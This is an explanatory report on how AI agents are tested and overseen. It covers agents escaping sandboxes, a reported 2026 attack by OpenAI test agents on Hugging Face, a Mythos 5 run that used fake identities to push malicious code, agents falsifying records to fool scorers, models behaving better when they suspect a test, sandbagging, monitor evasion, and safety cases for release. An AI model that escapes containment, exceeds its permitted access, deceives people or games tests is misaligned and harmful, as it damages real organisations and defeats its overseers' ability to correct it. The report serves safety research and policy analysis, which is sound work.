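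AI agents often work in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment that limits which files and networks they can reach. Anthropic tests whether models reach outside it. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test that gives a model a routine task in a sandbox with deliberate weaknesses and puts something useful outside it. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but misbehaved there far less often than earlier models.

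All of these tests deliberately tempt the model, so the rates don't apply to everyday use. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 complaints that users posted online. An AI classifier labelled 43% of them as overeagerness, about 7% as unauthorised access and 6% as reward gaming, and rated 3.4% as severe. The complaints are unverified, and nobody knows how many tasks went well for each one that went badly. Still, they show that users encounter milder versions of the same behaviour outside the laboratory.

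### The incidents of 2026

In July, OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack practice software. It had turned off many of the safeguards that its customers' models have. The agents were meant to work alone without internet access, but some got past those limits, found one another and attacked Hugging Face between 10 and 13 July. They ran their own code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

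In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board in under a week. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack. The investigators are from METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that took no payment from OpenAI for the work.

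Several agents wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside the task. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI has not published the exact instructions. Outsiders therefore can't judge how clearly those instructions set the limits. OpenAI says that no human directed the attack and that the agents went rogue.

According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the test's automatic scorer. They had already worked out how to produce the answer to any task in the test, but they assumed in their reasoning that the scorer would also check how they had got it. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the break-in could not have raised their scores.

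Impossible tasks seem to have played a large part. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to join in. However, one agent called the activity "clearly unethical" and left, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data.

OpenAI had several chances to step in earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. A security tool raised an alert on 27 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI also had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but had not switched it on for these tests. OpenAI says the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This is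 plausible, but an attack is easier to recognise after a month of studying it.

OpenAI then shut down the model responsible, locked away its weights and paused some of its training. The company now requires monitoring of its stronger models' reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests. After the most serious alerts, staff must halt the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

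The attack prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had got into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth case, from January. In all four, the instructions said the model was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected the test to the real internet. A search of about 481 million records found no other case as bad.

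In 9 of 43 test runs by AISI, Mythos 5 went beyond the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had left the internet connected on purpose, as it normally did at the time. In the worst run, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to persuade a volunteer to approve it. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) quotes AISI's account of that run and also describes how OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki as a message board and imitated its administrator's username. OpenAI apparently knew about this for months before the public did.

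### Early warning or engineering failure?

Techdirt objects to the word "rogue" as "unhelpful" because it treats software like a person and obscures more important issues. The word suggests that an agent was loyal and then turned on its developer, but none of these agents had been loyal, and training had probably rewarded some of them for the behaviour that caused the trouble. Blaming the agent also understates the responsibility of OpenAI, which set impossible tasks, turned off safeguards, left its monitoring off and missed the warnings.

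On this view, the July attack was an engineering failure, and engineers can fix each part of it. OpenAI's technical report tends to support this view, calling the attack an "outlier scenario" that required a rare combination of events. But OpenAI's post on the incident, published the same day, calls it a "warning shot" and says that today's models make loss-of-control incidents possible. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

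Whatever caused it, the July attack counts as "going rogue" if the term means only a harmful action that neither developer nor user wanted. The more important disagreement is about how stronger models will behave. Fixing the tests should also keep later models safe if faults in the tests caused the attack. But if training is producing agents that pursue a goal despite any obstacle and hide what they do, each fix will remove only one opportunity, and later models will find others.

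Researchers can compare these explanations by correcting the faults and running the test again. OpenAI did something like this and found that agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise its infrastructure when they had the instructions and software that customers get. In Anthropic's sandbox test, simple measures such as describing the sandbox and its rules cut the rate of reaching outside it by up to 96%. Both results favour the engineering explanation, but they also mean that good behaviour depended on people remembering to give the right instructions.

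It also matters whom the agents try to deceive, because a model that hides its actions from people is harder to correct than one that hides them only from an automatic scorer to game its reward. At least 20% of the agents Wijk and colleagues studied showed clear interest in tampering with records of their own actions. In the cases the researchers saw, the aim was always to fool the scorer. They found small falsifications in about 7% of the records. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its scorers or monitors read. The two accounts may refer to different logs, but somebody should find out, because investigators rely on such records.

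AISI's worst case is more troubling in this respect because the agent deceived people, although it was still trying to complete its task. When people challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered taking a new identity.

Some of the July agents also did things that are hard to explain as a simple pursuit of reward. They volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, so that others could learn how to cheat. OpenAI suspects that the collaboration came from training agents in teams. Developers could test this by training a model without teamwork and repeating the experiment. If the sacrifices stopped, they would be another unintended effect of training, but if they continued, there would be no good explanation for them.

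METR has proposed that companies log these incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated for their underlying "motives", according to The Decoder. This would provide more such evidence. At present, the public learns mostly about cases that companies choose to disclose or outsiders happen to detect.

Judging by what investigators have published so far, engineering faults explain most of the July attack. Companies will make such mistakes again, and a more capable agent could do far more damage before anybody noticed. If the agent were too capable to stop, an ordinary mistake could lead to loss of control.

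The evidence for that last step is indirect. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to be hiding in its models. The argument relies partly on experience with earlier models, and the report acknowledges that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. When Anthropic monitored its own models, it found unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it checked, and Anthropic says these actions were aimed at completing the user's task. That fits reward gaming much better than a hidden plan, although a model with a hidden plan would also behave well while people were watching.

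### What alignment training is meant to change

Security measures limit what an agent can reach, and monitoring gives people time to stop it. Alignment training acts earlier by changing which behaviour is rewarded, and therefore which habits the model learns. After July, OpenAI expanded its use of graders that judge how an agent completed a task as well as whether it did. It is also training agents to distrust instructions from other agents that lack the authority to give them, and to stay within their permissions during long tasks.

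A developer could also reward an agent for correctly reporting that a task is impossible. On such a task, the coding agent above gets nothing for honest work, so cheating scores higher on average unless the developer catches at least half the cheats. If a correct report earned 0.5, cheating would score higher only while $1 - 2d > 0.5$, or when the developer caught fewer than a quarter of cheats. If the report earned a full point, cheating would never score higher. The developer would have to check the reports, though, because an agent that got a full point for calling any hard task impossible would soon stop attempting hard tasks.

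Recent results suggest that developers can greatly reduce cheating. In Anthropic's sandbox test, recent Claude models misbehaved far less often than earlier ones, and the seven best models in Gray Swan's test all come from OpenAI and Anthropic. It isn't clear how much of this is due to alignment training, because the companies changed many things at once.

Progress has also been uneven. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra took unauthorised actions more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 in simulated cybersecurity tests, with the safeguards that block such actions turned off. Two months later, GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's test, which used ordinary office and coding tasks. OpenAI may have fixed the problem, or such tasks may not trigger it. Finding out which would require running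 GPT-6.2 Astra through AISI's simulations.

A good result on one test has misled people before. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5 in June, it judged the model's level of misaligned behaviour to be low and similar to an earlier model's. By early August, AISI had reported the runs in which Mythos 5 acted against real people. Models may also behave better because they suspect they are being tested. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic found signs that this suspicion shaped a choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit records.

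Even if each agent rarely cheats, cheating can become common when many agents work together. If each of 100 agents independently has a 0.8% chance of cheating, the chance that at least one cheats is about 55%. Many of the agents that see it cheat may then copy it. In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Agents that rarely cheat alone may resist copying better than the ones in those experiments, but we can't infer that from tests of single agents.

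The rate also doesn't measure how bad each case is. During the training run that OpenAI reviewed, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant, but serious cases rose sharply. AISI warns that harm could grow even if models don't cheat more often, because more capable models may find cheats that are more damaging and harder to detect. The hospital would be safer with an agent that cheats by skipping a test once in a thousand jobs than with one that cheats by breaking into the patient records once in a million.

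## What testing can and cannot show about a model

Developers and governments judge how dangerous a model is mainly through evaluations, which are structured tests of what it can do or how it tends to behave. One bad result can prove that a model is capable of something, but many good results prove much less. This is partly because the worst failures may be too rare to appear in a test, and partly because recent models often correctly suspect that they are being tested.

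### From a test to a claim about safety

To claim that an agent won't break into a hospital's network, a developer has to choose to test for that danger, design tasks that stand in for it, draw out the model's behaviour, score it, and infer how the model will act in use. Evaluators try to draw out the model's best work when testing for misuse, because a criminal will try hard to get it, and its worst behaviour when checking whether it might go rogue.

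| Step | How it can fail for misuse | How it can fail for going rogue |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a danger | Nobody thought of the attack | Nobody thought of the situation |
| Design tasks | The harmless stand-in is easier or harder than the real crime | The scenario is obviously artificial |
| Draw out behaviour | Attackers are more skilled than the testers | The model behaves well because it suspects a test |
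| Score it | Graders misjudge whether a plan would work | The scorer misses a cheat |
| Infer what happens in use | Attackers have more time and better tools | Customers set jobs unlike the test tasks |

*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of a misuse test that depended heavily on judgement. The concern was that the model could help people develop new kinds of chemical or biological weapons. Testing that directly would be dangerous, so participants had 16 hours to work with Claude Mythos 5.2 on other problems, including one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). Of the 16 people on that problem, 13 said they couldn't have finished in time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for submissions made with the earlier Opus 5.5. But no submission has ever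 scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

The model saved people a lot of time on plans that graders doubted would work. Anthropic decided this fell short of its capability threshold. Mowshowitz agrees, but he wants to know what score would have crossed it. He also doubts that the method would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance, since somebody may find a way around the model's weaknesses after the test.

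A low score can also come from sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it could. By December 2025, AISI had found that models could sandbag when told to, but had no evidence that they did so spontaneously, according to a summary by the law firm CMS, *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026). Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deceptive behaviour, explains that the EU's code of practice requires developers of frontier models to guard against sandbagging and to allow a safety margin for the limits of their risk assessments.

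Realistic tasks can be dangerous too. AISI gave agents internet access in its hacking tests because real attackers have it, and in July some agents used that access against real people. AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests, tightened internet access and added real-time monitoring before resuming most of its testing around the start of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A sealed-off network is safer, but an agent that can't reach any working website has a strong clue that its surroundings are fake.

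High scores can mislead as well. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, Claude Opus 4.6 looked for the test's answers and tried to decrypt them instead of solving the problems, according to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the think tank IAPS, notes that Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex both helped debug the software used to evaluate them, which would give a misaligned model a chance to sabotage it.

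Even an accurate test score may not predict how a model behaves in real use. Bengio and colleagues describe language models that became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, such as supporting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, after researchers trained them further to sound warm. They still scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable models. Tests can also make a model seem more dangerous than it is in use. AISI tested Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models, so the results may overstate the danger from the product.

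### What a clean result can show

Suppose a model passes every run of a test. If its true failure rate is $p$ and the runs are independent, the chance of $n$ clean runs in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of happening:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad \Rightarrow \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small.

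| Clean runs | Failure rate still possible | Possible failures a day in 100 million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 300 |
| 300 million | 0.000001% | 1 |

These are upper limits. A model that passes 10,000 runs may never fail, but the test can't rule out 30,000 failures a day. To support a failure rate below one in 100 million, the developer needs about 300 million runs without a failure. If each run took an hour and the developer ran 10,000 at once, the test would last more than three years, and the model would be long out of date by the end.

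Some serious failures are this rare. Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of hacking tests in which Claude might have reached the internet, and found three of the four known break-ins by its models. Counting each break-in as one failure, that is about one in 47,000. At that rate, a test of 10,000 runs would have an 81% chance of finding no failures. The search also missed a set of records from tests with internet access, and one of those records contained the fourth break-in.

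The formula assumes that the runs are independent. If 10,000 runs consist of 100 scenarios repeated 100 times each, and the model nearly always does the same thing in the same scenario, the developer has in effect run only 100 tests, and the bound is about 3%. Finding no failures also doesn't mean much if the developer found a failure earlier, trained the model to avoid it and then repeated the same test, because the model may have learned only to pass that test.

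The test tasks also have to resemble the real ones. If 1% of the jobs that customers give an agent are impossible, and the agent cheats on 5% of those, its overall failure rate is at least 0.05%. A test that included no impossible jobs could still produce 10,000 clean runs and an "upper bound" of 0.03%.

A developer can learn more from the same number of tests by testing only situations that tempt the agent to misbehave. Suppose one real task in 1,000 offers such a temptation, and the agent resists it in all 10,000 test runs. The number of failures the tests can't rule out then drops from 30,000 a day to 30, assuming the agent never fails without temptation. This is a good argument for tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. But the developer has to know which situations are tempting, and in July OpenAI's tests tempted hundreds of agents to attack another company, although nobody had designed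 the tests to do that.

The 3/n rule is much less useful for assessing misuse. A failure rate describes tasks that arrive more or less at random, whereas a criminal searches for a request that works and can then keep using it. If one phrasing in a billion gets past the safeguards, 300 million random requests probably won't include it, but a skilled attacker might find it in an afternoon. Bengio and colleagues describe researchers who got around models' refusals by putting harmful requests in the past tense. Testers therefore often measure safeguards by the time or money it takes to break them.

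### When a model suspects a test

In a UK government test reported in December 2026, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The figure appears in 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

Suppose that only the other 4% of 10,000 clean runs were informative. That leaves 400 runs, and the upper bound becomes

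$$\frac{3}{400} = 0.75\%,$$

or up to 750,000 failures a day in 100 million tasks.

This would be far too pessimistic if suspecting a test didn't change how a model behaves. In that case, all 10,000 runs would count and the bound would stay at 0.03%. The right figure depends on how much suspicion changes the model's behaviour, and the evidence on that is mixed.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured shifted the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the description was correct. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the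 models that most often wrote down a wrong guess about the test's purpose. So a test can make a model look less safe than it is, perhaps because the agent assumes that it should get past an obstacle when the testers want it to stop.

A test can make a model look safer than it is if the model behaves better when it knows it is being tested. In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, stating that it was "part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour". Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. These figures come from a single task, and peralice calls the comparison very tentative. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary coding task that had exploitable flaws but wasn't designed as a trap.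 If the result holds up, good behaviour in an obvious test is poor evidence of how Fable 5.2 behaves elsewhere.

The two findings may be compatible. peralice's extra line announced a test but also hinted at what it measured, and in Hsu and Arnesen's experiment, information about the test's purpose made the difference.

Apollo Research and OpenAI tested how much a model's behaviour depends on what it has learned about its scorer, according to 钛媒体's *当AI学会“看人下菜碟”* (2026), a Chinese article about their paper. They trained two copies of o3, an older OpenAI model, on invented documents. One copy learned that the company's leaders valued honesty but that the scorer rewarded finishing the task, even by lying. The other learned the reverse. Each copy was then given a task that required editing a file, but had to promise a supervisor not to edit it. The copy that had learned that the scorer rewarded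 finishing broke its promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the other.

So o3 largely followed the scorer rather than the leaders. In normal training, where the scorer rewards what the developer wants, this would look the same as following the developer's intentions. The researchers trained the beliefs into o3 because stating them in the instructions might have revealed the experiment.

Testers may also be wrong to ignore bad behaviour because a model thought nothing was real. During a test in July, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project, though AISI (2026) says this did no real-world harm. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then ran simulated versions of the test in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model frequently reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation, but its justifications were invalid. It also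 frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people.

Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in other companies' models. They recommend that testers count such behaviour as important evidence even when the model treats the situation as a simulation. Their recommendation is sensible, because an agent that treats a real hospital as a simulation and behaves the same way will do real damage.

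Newer models have behaved better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree on whether the cause is improved training or awareness of the test. Either would produce a good score, so the score alone can't settle the question. Apollo Research saw so much evaluation awareness in early versions of Opus 4.6 that it thought it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of US models within a few months.

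### Reading a model's reasoning and inner workings

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. Reading it can help show whether a model passed a test out of good habits or because it recognised the test. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper, notes that reading this text has helped researchers detect reward gaming during training. In AISI's sabotage tests, Mythos Preview was significantly more likely than Opus 4.6 to produce output that was misleading when compared with its written reasoning, a mismatch nobody could have spotted from the output alone.

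Checking a model's written reasoning works only while the model writes down the reasoning that matters. 凤凰网科技 reports that GPT-6 Astra, without any written working, solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous high among tested models was about 6 minutes. This suggests that a model could leave more of a plan out of its written reasoning than before, although solving a maths problem is different from planning a break-in.

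Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected. IAPS warns that competition may push developers towards models that don't reason in readable text. Much of what researchers know about sandbagging comes from reading models' reasoning, so losing that text could also make sandbagging harder to test for.

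Even a complete chain of thought can give the wrong reason for a model's action. When Mythos 5 justified an attack with an invalid argument that its targets were simulated, the argument may have caused the attack, or the model may have produced it to justify an attack it was going to make anyway. A monitor that accepted the argument would have let the attack through.

Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, could reveal what the model doesn't write. *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that such methods showed Mythos recognising tests and adjusting its behaviour without any sign of this in its reasoning. Mythos 5.2 may therefore have suspected a test even in the 4% of runs where its reasoning didn't mention the possibility.

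Anthropic uses interpretability to score its test records for evaluation awareness on a scale from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more counts as a record in which suspicion of a test shaped a choice. Mythos 5.2 scored that high in 43% of its records, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5, according to cheema. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this suspicion changes behavior, or in which direction. Without one, outsiders can't tell whether Mythos 5.2 would behave better, worse, or about the same outside a test.

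To check whether a model behaves better when it recognises a test, researchers can suppress the internal signal associated with that recognition and repeat the test. If the model then cheats more, its good behaviour probably depended partly on recognising the test. But the signal may also carry other information, such as that a request is strange or risky, and losing that information could also make the model behave worse.

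Bengio and colleagues say that monitoring a model's internal activity can be an efficient way to detect deception, but that current methods are neither robust nor reliable. These methods are more useful for finding a problem than for ruling one out. If a tool finds a signal of deception and the model behaves honestly once researchers remove it, they have evidence that the signal contributed to the deception. If the tool finds nothing, the model may be honest, or it may represent deception in a form that researchers haven't learned to recognise. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are poorly understood, including how well they work and where they fail.

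### What scientists agree on, and what they dispute

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between how models perform in tests and how they behave in the real world. With guidance from more than 100 experts, they conclude that current tests don't reliably assess what models can do or how they tend to behave. They also found that reliable testing before release became harder during 2025, as models more often distinguished tests from real use and exploited loopholes in the tests. Outsiders have even less information than developers, who often don't publish the results of their internal tests.

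There is less agreement about how much the worrying laboratory results matter. Researchers have shown that models can produce false information to complete a task, and can behave differently in training and in use. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that such behaviour might not carry over to real use. The attack on Hugging Face has since weakened that doubt about cheating, but it isn't evidence that models hide long-term plans. A UN panel of 40 scientists reported in July that AI systems had shown strategic deception, according to 钛媒体.

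Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Rules made too early may be ineffective or even harmful, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed. Their report makes no policy recommendations.

### Why aircraft and drugs are easier to test

Aviation regulators ask for more safety than test flights could demonstrate. In the US and Europe, a system failure that would destroy an airliner should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. By the 3/n rule, showing this through test flights alone would take 3 billion hours without such a failure, or more than 340,000 years of continuous flying by one aircraft.

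Engineers get around this with theory. They understand how a wing bends, so they can test one at 1.5 times the greatest load they expect in service and infer that it will hold under smaller loads. They also calculate the chance of rare failures from the rates of more common ones. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. That calculation doesn't hold if one event can disable both systems. In 1989 an engine on United Airlines Flight 232 broke apart and disabled all three of the aircraft's hydraulic systems. The same calculation for layers of safeguards against misuse depends on the layers failing independently.

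AI developers have no comparable theory of how a model behaves under strain. An agent that behaves well in one test despite a strong incentive to misbehave may misbehave in another where the incentive is weaker, and nobody can calculate its failure rate from those of its parts. Aircraft software is a closer comparison, because engineers can't test that for a billion hours either. Instead, they specify exactly what the software must do, then trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. Developers can't do this for a model, because its behaviour comes from billions of weights.

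Drug testing is more like AI testing, because researchers often can't predict a drug's side effects from theory. They have to give the drug to people and count how many have each side effect. If 3,000 people take a drug in a trial and none has liver failure, the true rate could still be 1 in 1,000, by the same 3/n rule. Regulators know that trials miss rare side effects, so they keep collecting reports after approval and can withdraw a drug. Developers can do the same with a model they run themselves, but not with an open-weight one.

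Drug researchers can infer more from a trial than AI developers can from a test. Random assignment lets them separate a drug's effects from everything else that happens to the patients. The results carry over reasonably well because future patients have much the same biology and take the same molecule. A drug also can't recognise that it is in a trial, but patients can, so researchers often don't tell them whether they are getting the real drug. The equivalent for AI would be a test that a model can't distinguish from real work, which developers are finding harder to build as models improve.

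Conditions also change much faster for AI than for drugs. A drug approved in 2010 is the same molecule today, but a developer may replace a model within months, and customers can connect it to new tools the day it is released. Attackers also adapt to safeguards, much as bacteria evolve resistance to an antibiotic, so an old test result on misuse may no longer hold even if the model hasn't changed.

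Bengio and colleagues note that AI companies' safety frameworks, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power, typically set no explicit numerical limits on risk. A company could set a limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion tasks, but nobody could currently check whether its model met it. According to AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AI progress has outpaced several of the practices for managing its risks. AISI plans to work with developers on better practices, which could later inform formal technical standards.

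## What would count as knowing enough before wide release

Nobody can yet prove that a frontier model is safe, so any rule for releasing one has to specify how much evidence is enough and who decides. Campaigners, companies and governments have proposed four main answers.

| Standard | Evidence that satisfies it | Who judges | What blocks release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus and public support | Scientists broadly agree that the system will be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supports building it | Nobody named | Either condition is missing |
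| Safety case with a risk limit | A structured argument that the risk in a stated use is below an agreed number | Ideally a regulator or independent reviewer | A gap in the argument, or a risk above the limit |
| Capability thresholds | Tests show that the model is below a dangerous level of ability, or that its safeguards are strong enough for the level it has reached | The developer | A dangerous ability without strong enough safeguards |
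| Staged release | Few or no serious problems among a small group of users | The developer, sometimes with a government | A serious problem at an earlier stage |

When the evidence is unclear, a consensus rule or a safety case requirement keeps the model off the market, while a developer using thresholds or stages will usually go ahead with release.

### Consensus, thresholds and stages

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until most scientists agreed that developers could build it safely and control it, and the public strongly supported building it. The ban wouldn't cover weaker systems, so a company could comply and still sell an AI agent that hacks into hospital computers.

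The statement doesn't say how to measure either condition. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the median researcher put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 5%, so there was plainly no consensus on safety. It's less clear what would count as one. Perhaps nine in ten researchers would have to put the chance below 1%, or below one in a million. Public support is easier to measure. Mowshowitz reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that 64% of people in the organisers' own poll agreed with the statement and 5% preferred the status quo.

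Scientists would also have to agree about a system that nobody has built. Amodei argues that weak models reveal little about how to align strong ones. If he is right, reaching a consensus may require building something close to what the ban forbids. A supporter of the ban could reply that people who want to build something that might kill everyone should have to prove it is safe first, however hard that is. That position is consistent, but it amounts to a ban with no foreseeable end.

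Capability thresholds postpone the question of what counts as knowing enough until a model is dangerous enough for it to matter. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes company policies under which a developer tests a model at set times and halts development or release if its protections can't manage the risks. For example, a developer could promise that if a model can guide a beginner through making a known pathogen, it will sell the model only with classifiers that withstand 1,000 hours of expert attack. This is practical because developers can already test for many abilities and can skip the extra work for weaker models. But the developer chooses the threshold, runs the tests, interprets the results, and can revise the policy later.

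Staged release gathers evidence from real use. Suppose a developer first gives an agent to 1,000 vetted customers, who each set it 100 tasks a day for 30 days. If none of those 3 million tasks ends in a serious failure, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of one serious failure per million tasks, as long as later customers set similar tasks. Few developers could run that many realistic tests before release. But this would be weak evidence about misuse, because vetting is meant to keep criminals out.

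Releasing a model in stages also helps only if the developer can correct a mistake. A developer can withdraw a model that it runs on its own machines but not an open-weight model, so the evidence for releasing weights has to be complete before release. A developer also can't use stages to learn about a disaster so large that even one would be unacceptable.

### A small safety case for one model

In a safety case, the developer writes down the whole argument for release so that a reviewer can look for weak points. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) uses a definition in which the argument applies only to a given context, so a case that justifies selling access to a model may not justify publishing its weights.

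Suppose a developer wants to sell access to an agent on its own servers, and its safety case covers only the danger of an attack that shuts down hospitals across a country. A criminal might order the attack, or the agent might carry it out while pursuing some other task. The top claim is that selling access for a year adds no more than an agreed amount to the chance of such an attack. Three sub-claims could support it.

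| Sub-claim | Evidence about misuse | Evidence about going rogue |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can't do it | Skilled testers, with the safeguards off, can't get it through a well-defended practice network | The same tests |
| The safeguards would stop it | Paid attackers fail to get past the refusals and classifiers, and staff close suspicious accounts quickly | The sandbox holds, and monitors catch attacks that testers have planted |
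| The agent wouldn't do it | It refuses even when the user disguises the request | It resists temptation in tests that it doesn't recognise, and in monitored real use |

Any one of these would be enough if it were certain. Since none is, the developer has to combine them. For an agent going rogue, let $c$ be the chance that it is capable of the attack, $a$ the chance that a capable agent attempts it during the year, and $f$ the chance that the safeguards fail to stop the attempt. The chance of an attack is then

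$$P = c \times a \times f.$$

With invented values of 5%, 2% and 10%, this comes to 1 in 10,000. Suppose the developer's next model is certainly capable, so $c$ rises to 100%. The chance of an attack rises twentyfold, to 1 in 500, even though the model behaves no worse and the safeguards are the same. If the new model is also better at getting past monitors, and $f$ rises to 30%, the chance is 1 in 167.

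So the claim that the agent can't do it is the first to fail as ability grows, and evaluators already struggle to support such claims. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's tests, and METR could not put an upper bound on its abilities without writing harder tasks. METR still thought it unlikely that Mythos 5 could fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on past trends and information from Anthropic. Relying on such evidence is reasonable, but it is much weaker than watching a model fail.

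When developers can no longer say that a model is incapable, they rely more on safeguards. The reviews on METR's website include two attempts to break companies' internal monitoring of agents. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring, and a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's. Both attempts found new vulnerabilities. It's better for a reviewer to find them than for an agent to, but a safety case needs an estimate of how many are left, which three weeks of successful attacks can't provide.

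The claim that the agent wouldn't do it has the weakest evidence, for the reasons in the previous section, chiefly that models often suspect they are being tested. This claim will matter more and more, because it is the only one of the three that, if true, could still protect people from an agent able to defeat every safeguard.

OpenAI has adopted the idea of safety cases, with reservations. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published in September 2026, calls them an "aspirational north star" and accepts that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The company thinks developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Most release rules apply later than that, but the earlier requirement is justified because the models that attacked Hugging Face in July did so during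 testing.

A regulator could also use safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommended that governments encourage companies to produce and share them, support independent reviewers, and consider using the cases to check compliance with future rules. A regulator that did this would need to decide how much risk is acceptable.

### A limit of 1 in 200,000

Suppose society accepts a 1-in-10,000 chance each year that AI causes a catastrophe, and developers release 20 frontier models a year. If the models share the allowance equally, each gets

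$$\frac{1}{10{,}000} \div 20 = \frac{1}{200{,}000}.$$

The yearly limit of 1 in 10,000 adds up to about 1% over a century. Whether that is acceptable depends on what "catastrophe" means. For an event that kills a million people, the limit allows 100 expected deaths a year, far fewer than many ordinary technologies cause, but for human extinction it allows 800,000.

The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects more risk than this limit would allow, giving a 10% chance that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress is rapid, and 2% if it is slow. Spread evenly over the years, these chances come to about 1 in 700 and 1 in 3,700 a year. The forecasts could be badly wrong, but a developer would need some reason to think so before using a figure of 1 in 10,000.

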